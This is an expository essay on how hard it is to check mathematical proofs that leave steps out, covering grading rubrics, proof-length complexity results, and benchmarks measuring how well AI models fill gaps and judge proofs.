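The proof keeps track of all the places that the path could have reached. Let U₁ = W₁, and let Uᵢ₊₁ consist of the vertices in Wᵢ₊₁ that have a neighbour in Uᵢ. We want to show that every Uᵢ has at least n/2 vertices:

1. No set can have more than n neighbours, so n/2 + αn ≤ n and therefore α ≤ 1/2. This means that U₁ has at least (1 − α)n ≥ n/2 vertices.
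2. If Uᵢ has at least n/2 vertices, it has at least n/2 + αn neighbours.
3. Wᵢ₊₁ leaves out at most αn of those neighbours, so at least n/2 of them are in Uᵢ₊₁.

By repeating steps 2 and 3, we find that Uₖ is not empty. To get the path, we pick any vertex in Uₖ, then one of its neighbours in the previous set, and so on back to U₁.

Step 2 has a gap because the hypothesis applies only to sets of exactly n/2 vertices, and Uᵢ may be larger. In the example, U₁ has at least 90 vertices, but the hypothesis applies to sets of 50. The missing argument takes one line. Any n/2 vertices in Uᵢ have at least n/2 + αn neighbours by the hypothesis, and adding the rest of Uᵢ can't remove any of those neighbours.

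This is how the two rubrics treat that gap and some other omissions in an otherwise correct proof:

| What the author leaves out | Expert rubric | Course rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller set in step 2, but the author shows awareness of the reasoning | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The smaller set in step 2, with no sign of that awareness | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Why α ≤ 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| What happens if n is odd | 0.9 | 0.9 |
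| How to trace the path back from Uₖ | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A proof that uses α ≤ 1/2 without explaining it can therefore pass under one rubric and fail under the other. For the gap in step 2, though, the expert rubric is no more lenient than the course rubric. A specialist would fill that gap almost without noticing, but a proof that leaves it unfilled loses at least a tenth of the marks, and it fails if nothing else in it suggests that the author knew the reason.

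This view has some merit. If the hypothesis had instead set an upper limit on the number of neighbours, larger sets could exceed it, and applying the hypothesis to Uᵢ would be a real error. An author who never checked the size of the set may just have been lucky. But the grader has to infer from the text whether the author checked, and two graders could easily reach different conclusions about the same proof.

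A written rubric also doesn't stop graders from applying their own standards. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the experts used only the expert rubric, but took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a proof relied on advanced theorems for its central steps or assumed without justification that something was finite. The experts seem to have been more lenient in complex analysis, often accepting unstated steps in standard calculations. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled their disagreements, so the final score alone doesn't show which proofs they disagreed about.

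Other graders use a more forgiving standard. In the second round of First Proof, a test in which AI systems try to solve research problems, the graders counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. Scientific American compares this to a journal accepting a paper with minor revisions, and reports that some answers were still borderline. The gap in step 2 would almost certainly be acceptable by that standard.

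### What specialists leave unsaid

Some omissions don't look like gaps to people in the field. The mathematician William Thurston, whom Weber quotes, recalled learning as a graduate student that every field has theorems and techniques that people use without proof, sometimes with no written source. He was suspicious at first, but found that people could explain these results or point to someone who could, whereas a checker who has only the paper has no one to ask.

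Mathematicians also use different definitions. *100 Questions*, a survey of mathematical conventions, asks whether rings are commutative, whether the empty graph is connected, and whether 0 is a natural number. The Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem was false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. People in one field may all give the same answer to such a question and never write it down.

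Take rings, which are systems with addition and multiplication, such as the whole numbers. Some mathematicians require a ring to contain an identity, an element that behaves like 1, and others don't. Suppose a paper in commutative algebra says:

> Let R be a nonzero ring, and choose a maximal ideal of R.

An ideal is a subset of R that is closed under addition and subtraction, and under multiplication by anything in R. It is maximal if it is not all of R and no other ideal lies between it and R. If R has an identity, then it has a maximal ideal by a standard theorem. If R has no identity, it may have no maximal ideal. For example, the rational numbers with their usual addition, but with every product defined to be 0, are a nonzero ring in the broader sense that doesn't require an identity, and this ring has no maximal ideal.

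An outsider who gives this counterexample is literally right, because the sentence is false if rings need not have an identity. But in commutative algebra, rings have an identity unless the author says otherwise. The author could answer the objection by adding "all rings have an identity" at the start, without changing anything else in the paper. If a report contains twenty objections like this, the author may miss another that points to a real error.

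The outsider's objection becomes useful when people outside the field use the result. For someone who works with rings that lack an identity, the omission is a missing hypothesis, because they could apply the theorem to such a ring and get a false conclusion.

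## Whether checking a proof with gaps is as hard as finding one

Even when the checker and the author agree on the conventions and on how much the author may leave out, the checker still has to find out whether the missing steps hold, which can be a lot of work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as a prime example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve, since anyone can check a finished grid. A proof with gaps resembles a grid with only a third of the empty cells filled in and a note saying "the rest is routine". The only general way to check that claim is to solve the rest of the puzzle.

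### The argument

The case for thinking that checking is as hard as finding has four premises:

1. To accept a gap, a checker needs evidence that someone can fill it.
2. The best evidence is a filling, that is, the missing steps written out.
3. A filling is itself a proof. Its premises are the earlier statements and its theorem is the next claim.
4. Nothing in informal practice limits how long a filling may be.

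If all four hold, a checker may have to find an arbitrarily long proof before accepting a text. In the extreme case, the author states a theorem and writes only "Proof. Clear." Checking this proof means proving the theorem, because the proof contains no steps.

In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege was already complaining that a proof easily looks short on paper if its author skips links in the chain (quoted in Buss 2021, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*). Filling a gap can also take a very long proof, even when the skipped claim is short. An example is the sentence "these axioms of arithmetic lead to no contradiction in fewer than t symbols", where t is an enormous number with a short name, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. If the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true and can be proved from them. But Buss explains that every such proof needs at least t^ε symbols, where ε is a fixed positive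 number, which is more than anyone could write down.

Someone who accepts stronger axioms can prove the same sentence briefly, by showing that the original axioms never lead to a contradiction. So the length of a filling depends on which axioms the reader may use. Gödel stated in 1936 that moving from one level of arithmetic to the next shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound.

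### Bounded and unbounded gaps

In March 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a closely related problem. Given a formula F and a number n, a machine can decide whether F has a formal proof of n symbols by trying every string of that length. Gödel asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with n on the best possible machine. If it grew only like n or n², a machine could do all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Mathematicians could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. Gödel considered such a machine entirely possible. According to *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* (Urquhart, 2010), the letter came to light around 1989, and its question can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem.

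P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time program for it would give one for every other problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-complete problem has such a program.

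Buss (1995) proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that Gödel's problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic, which has only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". The certificate is the proof itself, which must not be too long compared with the input. The input therefore has to give the length limit n in unary, as a row of n marks. In decimal, 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, so a proof of a million symbols would be far too long.

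Checking a sketch has the same status. Here is a precise version of the problem:

> Given statements S₁, …, Sₘ, where Sₘ is the theorem, and a number n in unary, does each statement have a formal proof, at most n symbols long, from the axioms and the statements before it?

This problem is in NP, because the m fillings together are a certificate. They have at most m × n symbols, and a program can check them one by one. The problem is also at least as hard as Gödel's problem, which is the case m = 1. Requiring a sketch to have at least ten statements wouldn't change that, since an author could put nine copies of an axiom in front of the theorem.

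Without the limit n, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Checking a sketch with one statement then means deciding whether a formula has any proof, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is undecidable for first-order logic. A program that tries all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a filling if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none.

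Mathematicians tend to estimate a gap in lines rather than symbols ("this needs another three lines"). *The undecidability of k-provability* (Buss, 1991) shows that limiting the number of lines does not make the problem decidable for the sequent calculus, a standard formal system, because a single line can be arbitrarily long.

These results are about the worst case, so they don't show that any particular gap in a journal article is hard to fill. Nobody has proved that the search must be slow just because the problem is NP-complete. The lower bound that Gödel claimed and Buss proved is only that a standard machine needs a number of steps roughly proportional to n. To argue that Gödel was too optimistic, Buss has to assume that discovering mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, which seems plausible.

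### How the longest gap sets the cost

The sketch problem is NP-complete however many intermediate claims the author has to supply, but in practice those claims can save an enormous amount of work. Suppose a proof has 20 missing steps, with 10 options at each. A checker with no sketch may have to try 10²⁰ sequences. If the author states some of the claims along the way, the checker can fill each gap separately, so the costs add up instead of multiplying:

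| Missing steps in each gap | Sequences to try | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (no sketch) | 10²⁰ | About 3 million years |
| 1, 2, 2 and 15 | About 10¹⁵ | About 32 years |
| 1, 2, 2, 7 and 8 | About 1.1 × 10⁸ | Just under 2 minutes |
| 5, 5, 5 and 5 | 4 × 10⁵ | 0.4 seconds |

The second row takes 2.5 billion times as many trials as the fourth, even though both have three intermediate claims and leave out 20 steps. The difference comes from the second row's one long gap, since its three short gaps add only 210 trials. Adding one more claim in the middle of the long gap cuts the time from 32 years to two minutes.

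Nobody checks proofs by blind search, and an expert may see only two sensible options at each step. With two options, the search takes about a million trials without a sketch, 32,778 with gaps of 1, 2, 2 and 15 steps, and 128 with four gaps of 5 steps. All the numbers are smaller, but the rows stay in the same order.

The calculation also assumes that the author's claims are on a good route to the theorem. Here is a proof that the cube root of 2, the fourth root of 2 and so on are all irrational:

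> For n ≥ 3, no nth power of a positive whole number is the sum of two such powers. If the nth root of 2 were a/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers, then aⁿ = bⁿ + bⁿ, which is a contradiction.

The first sentence of this two-line argument is Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1990, checking the argument meant proving that theorem, while anyone who ignored the argument could have adapted the textbook proof that √2 is irrational in a few minutes. So checking a given sketch can be harder than finding a different proof of the same result.

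### Ways to avoid the search

Mathematicians check each other's proofs all the time, so they must usually manage without long searches.

Checkers often recognize the missing step. An analyst who reads that a bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence can fill the gap by citing the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, because someone else has already found the proof. This is probably part of why the mathematicians in Weber's study accepted so many claims immediately. Recognition helps less when the step is new, or is standard in a field the checker doesn't know.

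In other cases, the author can give a short hint that makes the search unnecessary. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* lists several kinds of problem where an answer can come with such a hint, called a certificate, including some optimization problems. For example, suppose 2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 5, and the author writes that the largest possible value of x + y is 3. A reader might take a while to see why, but the check takes seconds if the author adds "take x = 1 and y = 2, then add the two inequalities". Those values give 3, and adding the inequalities gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y can't be larger than 3. Most familiar examples of easy checking have a certificate like this, and a gap is a place where the author left it out.

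A checker can also reject a claim by finding a counterexample, without trying to fill the gap. Suppose a proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. For n = 40, the expression equals 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41², so the claim is false. But counterexamples can be hard to find too. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The smallest counterexample is n = 906,150,257. Even a counterexample doesn't settle whether the gap is repairable or fatal.

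Finally, a checker may settle for less than proof, which is sometimes very safe. Two different polynomials of degree at most 20 agree at no more than 20 values of x. If an author says that two such polynomials are equal, the checker can pick a random whole number between 1 and a million and calculate both sides. The probability that a false claim passes is at most 1 in 50,000 for one test and 1 in 2.5 billion for two independent tests. Few claims come with such a guarantee. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime passes 40 tests in a row, from n = 0 to n = 39, before it fails.

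The first two premises are therefore too strong as descriptions of ordinary checking. The objection to the fourth is different: in practice there is a limit on gaps, but it applies to the effort needed to fill them, not the number of symbols. An acceptable gap takes only routine work to fill. A referee who can't fill a gap after a reasonable attempt can say that the author should have written more. The gap is then unacceptable for that reader, who still doesn't know whether the proof works.

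### What a failed attempt shows

If a checker spends a day on a gap without filling it, the claim may be false, or the checker may have missed the right idea. Even an expert may need a long time to find out which, as Wiles did with the gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A short argument that fills a gap in a proof is also short evidence that the gap can be filled. When no short argument fills the gap, nobody knows a general way to show this with equally short evidence. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* makes a similar point about problems without a solution, where it is hard to know whether one has looked hard enough. Sometimes there is short evidence that a gap can't be filled, such as a counterexample to the missing step, but a checker can't count on finding it.

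So "I could not fill this gap" is a fair report, and "this gap is fatal" needs evidence of its own.

### Wentworth's halting example

AI safety researchers have argued about the same question because they want to know whether people can delegate work to AI systems and then check the results, which would be more feasible if checking were easier than doing the work. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people expect checking to be easier because they are thinking of problems in NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition.

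In Wentworth's counterexample, checking that a program halts (eventually stops) is harder than writing one that does. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will.

Several replies point out that the person who wrote the program normally knows why it halts. If they include the reason with the program, the reader only has to check the reason. One commenter compares the example to building a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Building a twelve-inch pile is easy, and judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches is very hard, but the judge can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back.

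For proofs, this is good advice when the author is available and willing to write more, and it fits how referees work. But sending a proof back doesn't decide whether it is correct, and it isn't an option for a reader who has only the text.

In another reply in the thread, a commenter objects that the real difficulty is that an adversary can look for cases that fool the checker. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Someone answered that if making an error in a paper carried the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either.

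A commenter's example about prime numbers is closer to a gap in a proof. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The author already knows the factors, but a reader who isn't given them has to find them, as with Cole's factorization of 2⁶⁷ − 1.

One commenter argues that for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking a proof can never be harder than finding one, because if we have a good method for finding proofs, we can ignore the proof we received and use that method. This is correct, but the method only tells us whether the theorem is true, not whether the proof we received works.

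The commenters also disagree about how much it helps to have AI systems look for faults. A fault is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, which suggests that an AI system could search for faults and a person could confirm them. Another commenter replies that confirming faults one at a time never shows that none are left. Both points seem right, and gaps make the second problem worse. A critic who finds a counterexample can point to something specific, but if the author has left out an argument, the critic can only point to the omission, and the checker again has to look for an argument that fills the gap.

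### ProofGap

None of this shows how hard typical gaps are for current AI systems. The most direct evidence comes from *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026), which turned the steps of textbook solutions into separate proving tasks. The 3,015 exercises came from Boris Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis*, and together with a set of published solutions in Chinese they yielded 26,116 gaps, with a median of seven per exercise.

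A language model first translated each solution into a structured language that keeps its steps in order. Mostly automatic rules then made hidden information explicit, such as whether |x| means the absolute value of a number or the size of a set. They also split compound claims, such as "a < b < c" into three claims. Another program then produced a task for each claim, with everything established earlier as premises.

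In one of these tasks, the premises are that f is differentiable and that, if f is even, f(x) = f(−x) for every x. The goal is to show that, if f is even, f′(x) = −f′(−x) for every x. The published solution differentiates both sides of f(x) = f(−x), but the model doesn't get that hint.

GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, translated the tasks into Lean. Several language models compared each translation with the original solution, and people decided the cases that any model flagged. Every gap in the Lean version has a reference proof that Lean has accepted, so all of them can be filled.

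Xie and colleagues gave each model eight attempts at each gap and eight at each complete exercise, and checked the results with Lean. On the full set, three small models built for writing Lean proofs filled 32% to 35% of the gaps and proved 3% to 4% of the exercises. Together, Lean's standard automatic tactics filled 11% of the gaps.

The larger general-purpose models took a test on 280 gaps from 280 different exercises, balanced by topic and by the length of the reference proof:

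| Model | Gaps filled | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.86% | 21.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.86% | 13.93% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.07% | 8.93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.50% | 5.00% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.00% | 3.21% |

The best model filled four times as many gaps as it proved exercises. The difference was largest for definite and indefinite integrals, where GPT-5.6-sol filled 90% of the gaps and proved 2.5% of the exercises. Two models with the same score on gaps also had noticeably different scores on whole exercises, so filling gaps and organizing a complete proof seem to be partly separate skills.

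Length mattered a great deal:

| Length of reference proof | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 lines | 100% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| 3–5 lines | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 87.1% |
| 6–15 lines | 92.9% | 88.6% | 92.9% | 64.3% |
| 16 lines or more | 60.0% | 65.7% | 34.3% | 11.4% |

We would expect this pattern from the example about search effort. Almost all of these models can fill short gaps, and most failures are on the long ones. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the number of lines is only a rough guide to difficulty.

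The comparison between gaps and exercises is uneven because the models had more chances on the gaps. At eight attempts per gap, a typical exercise with seven gaps would get 56 attempts, compared with eight for the exercise as a whole. Each attempt was also limited to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is more likely to cut off a complete proof than a single step. A fairer comparison would give both tasks the same total budget, and the difference might well be smaller.

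ProofGap also leaves out much of what a checker does. The premises of each gap include the claims from earlier steps, so a model never has to check whether those claims are correct. The gaps are already written in Lean, so the model never has to interpret an ambiguous sentence. Most importantly, ProofGap contains no invalid steps, so its results don't show whether a model would reject a false claim or produce a convincing argument for it.

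They do show why a checker shouldn't conclude that a gap can't be filled just because it failed to fill it. GPT-5.6-sol failed on 34 of the 280 gaps, and all 34 have proofs. If a checker filled each gap with a probability of 87.86%, independently of the others, and rejected any solution with a gap it couldn't fill, it would accept a correct solution with seven gaps only about 40% of the time. The true figure could be quite different, because real gaps are not independent and the sample has a different mix of lengths from the full set. Some of the failures may also be due to the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean rather than to the mathematics. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which several models wrote many correct proofs in ordinary prose but almost none in Lean.

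### How hard checking is

In general, checking a proof with gaps is about as hard as proving the hardest claim the author left unproved, given what the text has already established. Checking can be easier if the checker recognizes the claim, finds a counterexample or accepts less than a proof.

Filling the gaps takes a small part of the work of finding the proof if the solution is written out in small steps, but nearly all of that work if the central argument is missing. An AI system that is better at finding proofs should also be better at filling gaps. A checker can then accept more correct sketches, but when it fails to fill a gap, it still needs a separate reason to call the gap fatal.

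## What current proof-checking benchmarks test and find

Unlike ProofGap, proof-checking benchmarks mix valid and flawed proofs, and they follow three main designs. We can compare them using the faulty proof about √2, with its false rule that a number dividing a² always divides a:

- The checker gives the whole proof a mark. On a scale from 0 to 7, a lenient grader might give that proof 6, since the repair takes one line.
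- The checker names the first wrong step, which here is the false rule.
- The checker gives a verdict with reasons. "Invalid, because 4 divides 2² but not 2" is a full answer. "Invalid, because a/b may not be in lowest terms" has the right verdict but the wrong reason.

Four benchmarks cover these designs. Language models wrote all the proofs in them, and people labelled the proofs:

| Benchmark | Proofs to check | Who labelled them | What the checker gets |
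|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems | Human experts | Problem and solution |
| QEDBench | Over 1,300 proofs for 272 university-level problems | 48 experts, in over 1,000 hours | Problem, proof and rubric |
| *Hard2Verify* | 200 solutions to 80 olympiad problems, in 1,860 steps | 52 annotators, in over 500 hours | Problem and numbered steps |
| VerifierBench | 888 proofs, from undergraduate to doctoral-exam level | Experts with PhD-level training | Problem and numbered steps |

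### Marks for the whole proof

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built IMO-GradingBench from solutions they had collected while preparing Google's Gemini Deep Think for the 2025 olympiad. Experts marked each solution from 0 to 7. The checker must place each one in one of four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). Only a rigorous and complete solution gets 7, so a small omission would presumably move an otherwise correct solution to "almost correct".

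The best of five models, OpenAI's o3, chose the right category for 54.0% of the solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44.3%. The categories are about the same size, so guessing would get about 25%.

The same Gemini model looks like an excellent grader in another experiment by Luong and colleagues. This time it also had a reference solution and grading guidelines, and it marked the work of 14 models. On the harder problems, its average mark for each model correlated at 0.93 with the experts' average, where 1 would be a perfect match.

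The extra material may have helped, but averaging also helped. Suppose a grader is typically wrong by 2 points, too high as often as too low, and its errors are independent. Over 30 problems, the typical error in the average is 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. Such a grader can rank models well even if it is unreliable on individual proofs.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tested the extra material separately. One of their datasets has 429 competition proofs that experts had marked out of 7, with 6 or 7 counting as valid. Another has 204 proofs with yes-or-no labels, mostly from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. The table gives the ordinary F1 score, not balanced F1:

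| Checker | 429 proofs, no rubric | 429 proofs, rubric | 204 proofs, no rubric | 204 proofs, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 54.8 | 70.8 | 37.2 | 39.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.0 | 79.9 | 63.1 | 61.4 |

The rubric helped the smaller model a great deal on the first dataset and made little difference elsewhere. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the overall gain is not significant. A checker they trained with reference proofs did about as well as one they trained with rubrics.

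The instructions about missing steps seem to matter more. On the 429 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 26% of the valid ones when its prompt required a rigorous justification for every step, and 95% of the proofs it accepted were valid. When another prompt allowed proofs to omit steps that follow with little reasoning, but not long calculations, the model accepted 79% of the valid proofs, and 74% of the proofs it accepted were valid. The prompts also differ in other ways, so their treatment of omissions may not explain the whole difference.

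Checking each step separately had a similar effect to the strict prompt. When a proof passed only if every step passed, the share of valid proofs that the model accepted fell from 79% to 36%. A small chance of failure at each step adds up over a whole proof, as it does over the seven gaps of a typical ProofGap exercise.

### QEDBench's judges

Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models grade the QEDBench proofs using the rubrics and pass mark described earlier. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while the most lenient model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%.

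The closest judge by this measure was DeepSeek-V3, which passed 72.2%. But similar pass rates don't mean that the judge and the experts passed the same proofs. The published error rates work out to roughly these numbers for every 1,000 proofs:

| Grader | Good proofs passed (of 677) | Flawed proofs passed (of 323) | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 677 | 0 | 677 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 594 | 128 | 722 |
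| GPT-5.2 Pro | 618 | 123 | 741 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 660 | 242 | 902 |

DeepSeek-V3 comes close to the experts' total partly because its two kinds of mistake offset each other. It passes about 40% of the flawed proofs and fails about 12% of the proofs the experts passed, the highest share of any judge. GPT-5.2 Pro has a higher pass rate than DeepSeek-V3 but makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

Whether models score proofs too high or too low depends on the subject. In combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging objects, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the models taking marks off for unstated steps that the experts often accepted.

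GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched the experts' almost as well when it was given the course rubric (a correlation of 0.67) as when it was given the expert rubric (0.69). Gonzalez and colleagues take this as a sign that the model applies its own standard regardless of the rubric. That may be true, but the experts graded only with the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course rubric faithfully should have agreed less with the experts.

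### Style and planted errors

Two of the QEDBench judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, also gave higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. The correlations are small, about 0.16, but a checker that responds to appearance can score well on a badly balanced benchmark.

Mahdavi and colleagues showed this with a rule that involves no mathematics. It rejects any proof of a problem that mentions a triangle, accepts any other proof that contains three hyphens in a row, and rejects the rest. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, another collection with human labels, the rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens.

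Planting errors in correct proofs is one way to make such shortcuts less useful. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, using the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They produced 48 solutions by choosing a target mark, then adding faults such as imprecise notation or a lemma used without justification until the solution deserved that mark.

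Two annotators gave the same mark out of 7 in 58% of cases and came within one point of each other in 85%. None of the 20 models in the study matched the human marks as closely as the annotators matched each other. A model can't realistically be expected to match human marks perfectly on this scale, since two careful people often differ by a point.

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own, so *Hard2Verify* uses unedited model-written solutions.

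### The first wrong step

*Hard2Verify* uses solutions to recent olympiad problems that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in numbered steps. The annotators could consult the official solutions, and about two thirds of them had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each answer went through three rounds of review after the first annotation.

The annotators had to judge whether each step was correct and sufficiently supported. A step that applies a theorem is wrong if the theorem's conditions don't hold. A step such as "case 2 follows by a similar argument" is acceptable only if the annotator has checked that the argument carries over. If a proof leaves out a case, there is no written step to mark as wrong, so the annotators mark the conclusion that depends on that case. Any step that relies on an earlier error also counts as wrong.

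The models got shorter instructions and no reference solution. They had to judge whether each step was correct and consistent with what came before, but their prompts did not specify how much support a step needs.

There are three tasks. The model can label every step, judge the whole answer (which is correct only if all its steps are), or name the first wrong step. These are the balanced F1 scores of five of the 29 models:

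| Checker | Every step | Whole answer | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Judging by the published rates, 158 of the 200 answers contain an error. GPT-5 marked at least one step as wrong in 148 of them, but when asked directly for the first wrong step, it named the right one in only 99. A checker can therefore reject a flawed answer without finding where it first goes wrong.

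Labelling every step is also easier than it looks, because an error makes all the steps that depend on it wrong. Suppose the first error in a ten-step answer is in step 4, and every later step depends on it. A checker that marks only steps 6 to 10 as wrong misses the first error but still gets eight of the ten labels right.

The weaker models failed mainly by accepting flawed reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B found the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed answers. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both a general claim that the author had proved for only one input and a proof by cases that omitted a case.

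Higher reasoning effort helped some models. For example, gpt-oss-120B's step score rose from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, so those attempts probably tended to miss the same errors.

### A verdict with reasons

VerifierBench requires the most complete answer of these benchmarks. Kong and colleagues had experts read each proof from start to finish, because the first mistake in a model's proof is often harmless. The experts recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, and explained what was wrong.

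In one of the proofs, the model tries to show that the circle is the shortest of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. It shows that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and so must be a circle, then concludes in its last step that the circle is the shortest curve. The experts called this step a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same kind of reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number, since any larger number n has a square bigger than n and so cannot be the largest. The experts also recorded a recoverable error, a mismatched sign convention in an earlier step.

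Mathematicians can prove with a separate argument that a shortest curve exists, so the proof has a repairable gap. VerifierBench counts an error as fatal if it breaks the proof as written, whether or not someone could fix it.

Recoverable errors include notation slips and small omitted justifications. A proof is scored as correct only if it has no errors of either kind, so it counts as invalid if the experts record even one small omission. The prompt tells the models to accept a claim only if the proof justifies it adequately, and to judge conservatively if a step is plausible but lacks support.

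gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, then compares each answer with the experts' notes. It is one of the weaker checkers on the benchmark itself, but comparing two explanations is much easier than checking a proof, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

A model scores 1 point for rejecting an invalid proof if it finds all the relevant errors and raises no serious false objections. It scores 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds minor false objections, and 0.5 if its reasons for rejecting the proof are mostly wrong. It scores 0 if it accepts the proof.

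For example, suppose a model rejects 60 of 100 invalid proofs, and its reasons earn full credit for 30 of them, 0.75 for 20 and 0.5 for 10. Its true negative rate is 60% if only verdicts count, but 50% (30 + 15 + 5 out of 100) if its reasons are graded too.

Across the 11 model configurations, the average true negative rate fell by 12.3 points, from 57.5% to 45.2%, when scoring also took into account the model's reasons for rejecting a proof. Models must have rejected more than 12.3% of the invalid proofs for imperfect reasons, because a rejection with a poor reason still earns half a point. The share would be about 25% if every deduction was half a point, and about 49% if every deduction was a quarter of a point. The true figure is probably in between.

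These are the results for six of the models, in percent:

| Checker | True positive rate, with reasons | True negative rate, verdict only | True negative rate, with reasons | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
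| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.3 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 47.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, at 65.1, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to matter. When the scoring also counted reasons, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.9 points and GPT-5.5 lost 18.2. Opus 4.8 rejected few of the invalid proofs, but it usually gave the right reason when it did.

Many of the wrong verdicts concern missing steps. At its highest effort, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, often about conventional omissions or harmless notation. For example, it rejected valid arguments that used a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, missing an unjustified logical leap in 51 of them and an incomplete argument in another 14. Making the model stricter or more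 lenient across the board would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

### Models as provers and as checkers

Kong and colleagues also compared the two skills on 31 doctoral-exam problems that appear in both ProverBench and VerifierBench. The models wrote proofs for these problems and judged 91 existing proofs of them:

| Model | Score as a prover | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced F1 |
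|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 62.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5 | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 99.5 | 41.4 | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9 | 32.5 | 48.5 |

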